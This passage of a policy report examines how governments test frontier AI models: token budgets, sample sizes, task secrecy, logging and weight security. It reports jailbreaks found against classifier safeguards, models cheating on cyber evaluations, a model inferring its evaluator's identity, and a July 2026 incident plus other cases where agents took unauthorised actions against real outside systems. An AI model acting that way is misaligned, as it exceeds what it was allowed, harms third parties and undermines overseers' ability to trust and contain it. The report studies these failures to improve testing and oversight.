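UK AISI's later work on GPT-5.6 was less reassuring. OpenAI again showed it the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback from the classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's own automated search had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a specialised AI chip, and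 the company had blocked the best attack it found. Without UK AISI's results, readers of the company's report could easily have thought the safeguards were nearly unbreakable. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing those results, though it still released the model.

### How computing budgets limit a test

Even with deep access, an evaluator can give a model too little computing power to show what it can do. Evaluators usually measure this budget in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model with a larger budget can explore longer, check its work and recover from mistakes.

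UK AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, shows how such limits weaken a conclusion. The institute used two cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete the other, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial systems.

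UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* qualifies both findings. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so UK AISI expected better results with more tokens. UK AISI also did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer networks in Cooling Tower. The ranges had no active defenders, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The small token budget probably made the model look weaker than it was, while the lack of defenders made it look stronger. The paper does not cite a lack of time or of access to the model as a limitation.

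In July, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how token budgets affected results across many models. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in its main cyber set only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

The token budget greatly affects UK AISI's estimates of a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimated rate of progress over the past year was also about 60% higher with the larger budget.

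According to UK AISI, the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a human would need, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. These tasks most resemble real attacks, which can take experts days or weeks. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide much of what this year's model can do.

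A larger budget doesn't always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing is most useful where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A small budget can also be useful. UK AISI limited its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and because without the limit the newest models succeeded too often to measure. Such a test can show whether models are improving, but it is a poor guide to the most any model can do.

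Larger tests are hard to pay for. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each, as the AI Security Institute explained in earlier research. The institute has since released a free tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough and continues where the result is uncertain.

The developer can also limit the budget, intentionally or not, by capping how many tokens an evaluator may use on the developer's computers. Charnock and colleagues note that the ordinary limits on a commercial product may prevent evaluators from getting statistically meaningful results. An evaluator short of time can run several attempts at once, but a long attempt still takes just as long.

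### What ten attempts can show

The number of attempts matters as well as their length. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed two ranges, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

Suppose UK AISI had been able to make only a few attempts at Cooling Tower. If the model's true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, it fails all *n* attempts with probability 0.7^*n*. The table gives the chance of no successes for this rate and two others.

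| True success rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 93% | 80% | 48% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 60% | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |

With one attempt, the evaluator would probably have reported that the model couldn't complete the range. With three, it would still have made that mistake about a third of the time. The evaluator would need nine attempts to bring the chance below 5%.

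Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six. If the true rate for Cooling Tower were only 7%, ten attempts would produce no successes almost half the time, and the evaluator would need 42 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Real attempts may not meet these assumptions. If a model keeps failing at the same step because it lacks one skill, repeating the attempt adds little information. If testers improve their prompts between attempts, later ones are more likely to succeed. The success rate also applies only to the model version, budget and tools tested. A model may also succeed by cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating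 in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check how a model succeeded before they count the result.

Small samples also make comparisons between models uncertain. On The Last Ones, the April version of Mythos Preview succeeded 3 times in 10 and the May version 6 times in 10. If both versions had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The May version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it had improved, and UK AISI reported stronger cyber results for it overall. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, which also succeeded on The Last Ones 3 times in 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests. The results on The Last Ones alone can't settle that argument.

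Results on some of these tests have since become less uncertain as models have become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at UK AISI's hardest cyber test, which puts its true success rate at about 74% or higher, by the same kind of interval. But the uncertainty will return whenever evaluators build a harder test that models pass only occasionally.

Occasional success still matters because an attacker can usually try again. At a true success rate of 30%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator making the same ten attempts at a range, at 100 million tokens each, could use a billion tokens. If a developer capped the total at 300 million, the evaluator could make only three full attempts and would have a one-in-three chance of missing the ability. A report that a model failed therefore means little unless it gives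 the number of attempts, the budget for each and the version tested.

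## Who writes the tests and who may see them

A large budget and many attempts are of little use if the tasks are bad or the developer has seen them beforehand. A developer that can read the tasks can point out a wrong answer key and fix the weaknesses the tasks expose in its model, but it can also train the model on them. If it can't read them, it has to accept a damaging result without being able to check it.

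Suppose an evaluator has 100 hacking tasks and a model can solve 40 of them. The developer obtains 30 of the tasks, 12 of which the model can already solve. If worked solutions end up in the training data, the next version may solve all 30, which would raise its score to 58 without any real gain in skill. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse or fail those 30, the score falls to 28 and the model looks safer than it is. Companies usually want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities.

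The evaluator could detect either change by comparing the model's results on the two groups of tasks. The model would still solve 40% of the 70 tasks the developer never saw, but all or none of the others. The comparison requires a steady supply of new tasks, and only scarce experts can write good ones on pathogens or industrial control systems.

Developers also have good reason to worry about mistakes in the tests. A question may have two reasonable answers, or the language model that marks the replies may count vague, harmless text as dangerous help. A company can't tell whether either happened if it learns only that its model gave useful advice on 35% of questions about toxins.

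### How tasks reach the developer

An evaluator that refuses to hand over its tasks can still reveal them by running the test. Encryption protects each prompt on its way to the developer's computers, but the prompt must be readable there for the model to process it. Companies often keep records of prompts to investigate faults and detect abuse.

How much the developer could learn depends on the type of task. If the task is a set of questions, the developer could see all the questions, but not the marking scheme unless the evaluator marks the answers carelessly. For example, if the language model that marks open answers ran on the developer's computers, the experts' marking lists would go there too. An evaluator can avoid this by marking with an open-weight model on its own machines.

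A capture-the-flag exercise reveals less at first if the evaluator hosts the target network, because the developer can see only the commands the model sends and the replies it receives. But when a model completes the exercise, the full solution, including the flag, has passed through the developer's computers, so more capable models reveal more about the test.

The developer also knows which account the prompts come from, because it set up the access. It could give that account a more cautious version of the model than the public will get. There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has done this to UK AISI or CAISI, or has trained on their tasks, but developers would hold most of the records that could prove it.

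### What a promise not to log secures

UK AISI addresses this problem by asking companies for "non-logging guarantees", promises not to record the test traffic. If a company keeps its promise, no copy of the tasks should remain on its computers after the model has answered. Staff then can't study the tasks later, and no automatic process can add them to the next model's training data. The second protection may matter more, because a company could train on test tasks by accident.

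The promise does not stop a person or a program from reading prompts as they arrive. The company will probably still know when the tests ran and how many tokens they used, which gives a rough idea of how long and difficult the tasks were. The evaluator's own report may reveal more. The promise also does not stop models from recognising a test and behaving differently, since they can do so without any stored record.

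Some safeguards can be tested only if the developer keeps records. A safeguard that bans suspicious accounts, for example, adds up warnings across many conversations, so it can't work without logs. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, the warnings its attacks triggered were the main evidence that OpenAI would have caught a real attacker. A sensible agreement would therefore forbid logging in tests of a model's abilities but allow it in tests of safeguards, for a stated purpose and a limited time.

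If the developer has no logs, the evaluator may hold the only full record of the test, and a developer that disputes a result has to ask the evaluator for the evidence. The evaluator could hand over the transcripts for the disputed tasks and stop using those tasks. The developer could then check the result without seeing the other tasks.

### What UK AISI fixes in advance

The UK AI Security Institute says its preregistration covers the tasks, the scoring rules, the claims that the report may make, the baselines, the ways in which the model might cause harm and guidelines for elicitation. Staff leave the final prompts, tools and model settings open because they can find out what works only by trying things on the model. This is reasonable, but elicitation can change a score a great deal. A team that spends three days improving its prompts for one model and one day for another will make the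 first look more capable, even if it scores both by the same rules. The institute considers how much effort to spend on each model a key question. It could reduce the problem by fixing the hours and computing budget beforehand, while still leaving the prompts open.

Medical researchers usually preregister trials in a public register, so anyone can compare the plan with the published results. UK AISI's preregistration mainly serves its own staff and reviewers. A developer that suspects the institute of changing its scoring rules after seeing the results can't check this unless the institute shares the plan. UK AISI could deposit a sealed copy of the plan with a third party before each test and open it only if there is a dispute.

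UK AISI keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, but it also wants companies to trust its results and fix what it finds. In October 2024 it was still working out with them how much to share "without revealing our full testing methodology".

How much testers should share with the developer probably depends on the finding. If they get around a safeguard, the developer needs to see the actual attack to know what to fix. If they report that a model is good at chemistry, the scoring rules and a few sample transcripts might be enough for the developer to spot an obvious mistake. Findings that touch on national security are harder to share, and the institute had not settled how to disclose them to a developer.

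### The companies' questions in 2024

Developers complained about the lack of information within months of the institute's launch. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that companies wanted UK AISI to speed up its tests. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, reported that the companies wanted to know what the tests were meant to achieve, how long they would take, and what would happen if the institute found a fault.

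The institute could have answered all of these questions without revealing any tasks. It could have published its aims, a timetable and a procedure for handling faults without helping anyone cheat.

The government replied vaguely that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and expected them to take "any relevant action" before launch if it found risks, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. Hogarth's statement defended the existence of the tests, but the companies had asked how the tests would work. His statement also went further than the Bletchley statement.

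UK AISI answered part of the complaint in October 2024, when it published its three tiers of testing and how long each would take. It still had no agreed way to deal with faults. It wrote that evaluators and companies needed a shared standard for how much ability is too much and for what a company should do when a model reaches that level.

### Choosing the risks, writing the tasks and setting the threshold

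A government can write the tests without deciding what counts as dangerous. Judging whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, for example, takes three steps that different parties can carry out: deciding that hacking is worth testing, writing the tasks, and choosing the score above which the ability is a serious concern.

UK AISI's early tests show how this can work. In May 2024, AISI (2024) published results for models from several major companies.

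The British government chose which risks to test for. Before the Bletchley summit it published a paper on misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards, and techUK reported that these became the focus of the institute's pre-deployment testing. The institute regards this choice as a benefit of independent testing, since a developer might prefer to avoid an awkward subject.

UK AISI was responsible for the tasks and the method of scoring them. Depending on the task, it measured whether a model complied with a harmful request, answered a question correctly, or completed a piece of work, such as a coding challenge.

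The institute does not appear to have had a threshold for action. Five months later it had only "begun work" on identifying the abilities that should trigger it. It could report how often a model complied with harmful requests, but there was no agreed rate at which the developer had to act. The companies applied their own standards and decided whether to keep offering the models.

The institute wanted to change this by attaching a set of tests to each threshold and specifying in advance which results would exceed it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union had recognised that governments have a significant role in setting thresholds.

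Setting a threshold before the test prevents either side from moving it after seeing the score. Publishing it also lets a developer plan. But if a developer knows that a model needs extra protection once it solves half the tasks, the developer has a reason to stop improving its elicitation at 48%. A secret threshold avoids this, but then the developer can't tell whether its model will exceed it.

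### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

The American government chose to keep both the tasks and the threshold secret. President Trump's order limits the benchmark to advanced cyber capabilities and assigns its development to the three agencies that designed the review framework. The NSA's director makes the key decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

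The order's wording is unclear about what the director determines. Read literally, it has the director set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director decides whether each model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director does both. The difference may not matter much in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold and controls the scores largely decides which models exceed it.

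The order sets no score at which a developer should withhold a model from the public, so covering a model does not mean it is dangerous.

Outsiders know very little about how officials use the benchmark. The thresholds are classified too, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, as reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

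Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that classifying the tasks stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Classification also prevents developers from training on the tasks, but only if the NSA can keep the tasks off the developers' computers. Sending classified prompts to a company's ordinary servers would expose them to people without security clearance. The NSA would therefore have to run the model in a secure facility, or use only unclassified tasks on the company's servers.

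The rules on what developers learn are much weaker. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the agencies decide what is appropriate. The British government used the same phrase in 2024. Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their models scored, but notes that developers without clearance may not. A company could then know that its model is covered without the engineers who built it knowing why.

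A developer can't find out whether its model is covered without approaching the government, even if it would rather keep an unreleased model to itself. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warned clients that the threshold for coverage may never be public and advised developers of models with strong cyber abilities to contact federal agencies.

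In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the director decides. American export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length that brought a product under control but kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy thinks developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

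The simplest public trigger would be the amount of computing used in training, which a company knows in advance. But as De Mooy acknowledges, companies can stay just below such a limit, and further training can make a model much more capable at little cost. A public trigger would therefore work best for deciding which models to test, with secret tasks to measure what they can do. This would answer most of the companies' practical questions without revealing the benchmark.

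### Joint and open tests

The evaluator can also design a test with someone else. In the safeguard tests of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic explained their defences to the government testers and discussed results with them during the work. Working together makes it easier for both sides to correct mistakes. It also lets the developer try to steer the testers towards subjects where it expects to do well, and an outsider who sees only the final report may not notice.

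A government can reduce that risk by working with a company other than the one under test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Scale supplies data to AI developers, so it is not a complete outsider, but it has less at stake in any one model's score than the model's owner does. Publishing a benchmark lets other specialists check it for errors, but developers can train on any questions that are made public. Some of the most useful chemistry questions may also be too dangerous to publish.

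Open software avoids part of this dilemma. On 10 May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to write and run its tests. It is for start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Inspect can send prompts to a model, give it tools and score its answers, and UK AISI can share it while keeping its own tasks secret. A developer can run Inspect on its own tasks and report faults in the software, but it can't find errors in questions it hasn't seen.

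NIST is trying another combination in a separate programme, AI Technology Evaluation. Developers volunteer models for testing on data they have not seen, in an isolated environment that NIST provides to keep the data out of training sets (NIST, 2026). All models are tested on the same data, with the same measures and scoring. The first tests, listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so the programme does not yet measure dangerous abilities. A similar test of an unreleased frontier model would hide the tasks from the developer, but the developer would have to trust the government with the model.

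### Who can challenge a mistake

The more of a test a developer can see, the easier it is to prove that a result is wrong. The table compares the designs on this point.

| Design | What the developer can see | Who can challenge an error |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's confidential tests | The findings and as much of the method as UK AISI shares | The developer, informally, in technical discussions |
| Classified American benchmark | Assessments that officials consider appropriate to share | Officials with access, while the order gives developers no appeal |
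| Joint tests of safeguards | Attacks, results and some of the testers' methods | The developer or the evaluator, during the work |
| Open software with secret tasks | The code but not the tasks | Anyone for the code, only the evaluator for the tasks |
| Fully public benchmark | Everything | Anyone, although developers can train on the tasks |

UK AISI is not a regulator, so an error in its tests has no automatic legal effect, and an informal challenge may be enough. A mistake in the American benchmark could affect a developer more, since a model wrongly classed as covered might spend up to 30 days in review. If a dangerous model were wrongly left out, it could be released without a review, and its developer would have little reason to complain. Appeals by developers would therefore correct only some errors.

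De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons, with only narrow redactions for national security, and to be able to appeal to a different government authority. A developer investigated by the European Commission already has comparable rights, since it can see the case file and reply before the Commission fines it.

The Federation of American Scientists proposal would also help with errors that developers have no reason to report. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the classified standard. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on the developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision, and the extra step would take time.

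These centres would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could probably catch a broken task or a wrong score, but they might be slower to object if the NSA set the threshold where it suited its own interest in using the models. An assessor with security clearance that reported to Congress would be freer to object, and could check the tasks without revealing them to developers.

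## Protecting model weights, trade secrets and dangerous findings

An evaluator needs to keep its tasks from the developer, but the developer has secrets too, and the most valuable are the model's weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, train away its refusals and pass copies to others, and the developer cannot get them back. A leak from a test could therefore give criminals a dangerous model.

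If a model leaked during testing, the developer could lose a technical lead that took years and a great deal of money to build, while the evaluator would mainly lose its reputation. Each team of testers adds people, accounts and computers that the developer doesn't manage. A public body that tests several companies' unreleased models is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. A company could therefore sincerely want outsiders to test its model and still conclude that deep access is too dangerous.

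This is a serious argument, but it combines five concerns: theft of the weights, disclosure of training methods or unreleased products, leaks of dangerous findings, harm that a model causes during a test, and the staff time and delay that testing involves. These concerns arise from different kinds of access, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another.

### RUSI's analysis of the risks

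Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, analysed the security risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and governments, and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. The table gives some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

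| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
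| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Overall, they consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, and prompts and test results among the least risky. They still rate prompts as high-risk for bypassing safeguards, but that is hardly a reason to refuse a safeguard test, since its purpose is to find out whether anyone can bypass them.

Google supported the project, and a long list of dangers suits developers that want to limit access, but Hurel and colleagues argue for protections matched to specific threats instead of blanket restrictions. They call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They studied private evaluators and independent researchers, not government bodies, but a government tester with the same access would create most of the same risks.

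They recommend that developers and evaluators agree on common terms for levels of access, perhaps the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, and on shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access. They also want both sides to collect data on which threats materialise, so that the ratings don't depend on expert opinion alone. Their list of controls makes the developer responsible for every technical measure. This makes sense because the developer runs the computers, but it also means that a company that hasn't built a secure way to test its model can cite that as its reason for refusing access.

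### Theft of the weights

The danger is greatest when a tester can read the weights or receives a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone then posted the full model, including its weights, on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. This is the closest example in the RUSI report to a leak through outside testing. The model could be leaked this way only because Meta had let copies leave its computers.

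Governments usually test a model remotely while it stays on the developer's computers, which prevents the weights from leaking this way and barely limits most tests. Developers can remotely provide a helpful-only model, a way to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning, so fear of losing the weights is a weak reason to refuse any of them.

Someone could still copy much of a model's ability by training another model on a huge number of its answers. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. A stolen evaluator account would be well suited to this, because it may have high usage limits and no safeguards, and heavy traffic from it looks normal. Criminals have exploited similar third-party access. In August 2025, attackers stole the login tokens of an outside chatbot service and used them to take large volumes of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts.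 Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically. Neither weakens a test, as long as logins don't expire while it is running.

Protecting secrets is harder when a tester needs to see inside the model. Under structured access, the tester sends an instruction, such as to measure the activity in one part of the model, and the developer's computers carry it out and return only the result. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can still reveal details of a model's design, such as its size. Such details would interest a rival but would not be enough to rebuild the model.

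A secure enclave could let an evaluator test a model without getting its weights or showing the developer the test tasks. The enclave is a part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside it. The developer would send in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator its encrypted tasks. Before releasing its decryption key, each side would check a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program running in the enclave. That program would then run the test and output only the results both sides had agreed to share.

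Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the technology isn't ready for routine use. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still need all parties to be online at once, and such tools probably need to become more efficient before they can reliably handle large computations.

For now, the most sensitive work may have to take place in a building that either the developer or the government controls. On the developer's premises, testers can read internal reports in a locked room, under escort, without taking anything away. This works well for documents but badly for secret tasks, because the evaluator would have to put the tasks on the developer's computers. In a secure government facility, officials can use classified tasks, but the developer has to hand over the weights and trust the government to guard them. The better site depends on which secret would do more harm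 if it leaked, which is probably the weights in a test of ordinary hacking skills but may be the tasks in a test based on classified knowledge of nerve agents.

### Training methods and unreleased products

Rivals can learn more about how a company trains its models from documents than from the models' answers. An evaluator may want some of these documents, such as an outline of the training data, internal test results or a description of the safeguards. The test also reveals that a new model exists and roughly when it will launch.

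There is good evidence that employees and contractors leak such information, but much less that evaluators do. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the computing centres where the company trains its models. An Anthropic contractor left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning, though there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who reviews several companies' models may unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another.

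UK AISI uses code names and lists the staff who need to see the material, which addresses both problems. It could go further and assign different people to read each company's documents, while letting everyone compare the scores, but then fewer colleagues could check each other's work. Security vetting may catch people who would steal secrets deliberately, but it helps less with careless ones. Vetting also takes time, so an evaluator has to start long before a developer offers a model.

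The model under test may also work out what the code names conceal. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, an AI agent in an isolated environment identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some research activities. If a test environment contained traces of earlier work, one company's model could pick up information about another company's model and send it back to its developer's computers with the rest of the test traffic. Starting each test in a clean environment would prevent most of this without limiting what the testers can do.

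### Dangerous findings

A successful test may produce a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards, or detailed advice on making a weapon. Testers are most likely to obtain such material when they have a helpful-only model, can see live classifier scores or can fine-tune the model. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that evaluators might also create systems that pose higher risks than the ones they started with and would need stronger protection.

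UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so it must hold much of this material. None of the RUSI report's examples involves an evaluator leaking it. There is little sign that such leaks are common, so the argument for caution rests on how much damage one could do.

The least burdensome protection is to limit who can see a finding rather than who can look for it. An evaluator can store the details of an attack separately from the scores, encrypt those details before sending them to the developer, and tell most of its staff only that the attack worked. It can also run regular penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into its systems.

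Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours. This would help the developer fix a flaw quickly. But a government might object if the finding rested on classified information or if officials wanted to warn other agencies first.

### Staff time and delay

Testers need help from the engineers who know a model best, often in the weeks before a launch, when those engineers are busiest. Giving testers deep access takes the most time. For the safeguard tests of 2025, OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI, and Anthropic's staff were at times in daily contact with the testers. Security measures add to the work, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have no staff with the experience or time to set them up.

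One proposal is for each company to appoint one person to coordinate the test, and for the company and the evaluator to follow a published standard so that they spend less time negotiating terms. The AEF-1 standard, for example, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. A developer could also build a secure testing interface once and reuse it for later models.

These measures should make a test easier to run without weakening it. A shortage of engineers is a real problem for a small company, but a large company can hire more and should not describe the shortage as a security risk.

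### The incident of July 2026

The clearest recent evidence of harm from testing comes from a government evaluator. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. UK AISI then discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions toward real people and organisations. It identified 19 such actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, which involved seven models.

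*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. UK AISI reported none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

The agents did not break out of their test environment. UK AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time. It found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

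UK AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and said it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved.

Developers therefore have a legitimate interest in how an evaluator contains their models. A company that supplies a model without its usual safeguards depends on the evaluator to provide others. If the model harms someone outside the test, people may blame the company as well as the evaluator. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says this incident and similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic raise questions of authority, attribution, accountability and evidence. A testing agreement could settle some of these questions in advance, such as who may stop a run,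 who must warn the people affected and who pays for any damage.

The incident also delayed testing. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the pause, which might help explain why UK AISI did not get that model before launch. But Anthropic has not given this as a reason, and the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

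Developers can't use the incident to argue that they should do all the testing themselves, because their own containment has failed too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that spent several days hacking Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened during tests that the same outside partner had built, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that OpenAI disclosed another case involving a misconfiguration by Irregular, a private testing company. OpenAI also said it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers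 to improve how they run high-risk tests.

Cutting off a model's internet access is the simplest way to contain it, but real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may understate what they could do with the model. UK AISI chose finer controls on network access, which should keep the test more realistic. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends limited permissions, logins that operators can quickly revoke, and practice in shutting a test down. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. UK AISI (2026) likewise concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A developer could reasonably make measures like these a condition of access.

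Containment also depends on good records, which complicates UK AISI's request that developers not log its tests. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, after discovering that the search had missed some transcripts. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing test sessions for security reasons. The request and the recommendation can both be met if the evaluator keeps the full record and watches the test live, while the developer has someone on call who can switch off the model. The developer would then have to trust the evaluator's monitoring, so it could fairly ask to inspect it before the test.

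### When a restriction is justified

Hurel and colleagues list proportionality among the principles behind their controls. Applied to a government test, it could mean that a developer's restriction is justified if it meets three conditions:

- It addresses a named risk.
- No narrower measure would deal with that risk.
- The evaluator's report discloses how the restriction affected the results.

A developer should have to name the risk because the word "security" can cover all five of the concerns above. If a company says it fears theft of its weights, the evaluator can offer to work remotely, but the two sides cannot negotiate a safeguard if the company says only that access would be insecure. European law already limits the Commission to requesting data that is "strictly necessary", and looking for a narrower measure would hold the developer to the same standard. The limits of a test should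 be disclosed so that readers can allow for them. The developer usually knows more about the risk than the evaluator and may exaggerate it, so the evaluator should be free to record any disagreement.

A developer can let an evaluator fine-tune a separate copy of its model on the developer's own computers, so that the evaluator never holds the weights. The RUSI ratings seem to support refusing to allow fine-tuning, because they count it as a way of changing the model's internals. But much of the danger behind that rating is that someone could tamper with the model everyone else uses, and a separate copy avoids this.

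By fine-tuning the model, the evaluator might still make it more dangerous than the version it received. The developer could limit who may use the modified copy, keep it in an isolated environment and delete it after the test. Refusing all fine-tuning would therefore usually be broader than necessary, and especially hard to defend if the company sold fine-tuning to customers.

Developers would still sometimes have good reason to refuse tests of a fine-tuned version. A developer may have no working fine-tuning system for a new model a week before launch, or the evaluator may not yet have fixed a known weakness in its containment, as with UK AISI's riskiest cyber tests in August 2026. The evaluator should then report that it did not test a fine-tuned version and may have underestimated the danger.

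It is much harder to justify a contract that forbids the evaluator to reveal which version it tested, for how long, with what access and with what computing budget. The version's name might give away an unreleased product, and the exact settings of a classifier might help an attacker, but the evaluator could use a code name until the launch and describe the settings in general terms. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing that testers had eight days, remote access, no safeguards and 100 million tokens for each attempt. UK AISI has already published such details, including the token limit for Mythos Preview and the fact that it switched off the developers' cyber safeguards in the July 2026 tests.

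Such a ban would also make disclosure impossible, because an evaluator that can't name the conditions can't explain how they limited its results.

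## Who may publish the results

An evaluator may be allowed to describe its test conditions but not to publish its findings. The developer may have a contractual right over the report, and officials in the evaluator's own government may also have power over it. Neither the American announcements nor the British memoranda settle who may publish, so the best evidence is what evaluators have published and what they have left out.

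### From checking facts to forbidding publication

A contract or an official position can give someone the power to check a report's facts, redact it, or delay, approve or forbid its publication. Some of these powers should worry a reader much more than others.

Some arrangements let the developer only point out factual errors in a draft report. The developer knows which version of the model it supplied and whether a fault on its servers spoiled a test run, so its comments should make the report more accurate. Readers lose little information as long as the evaluator decides which corrections to accept. The developer could still argue over wording until officials tire and give in, but the evaluator can discourage this by publishing the developer's comments with the report.

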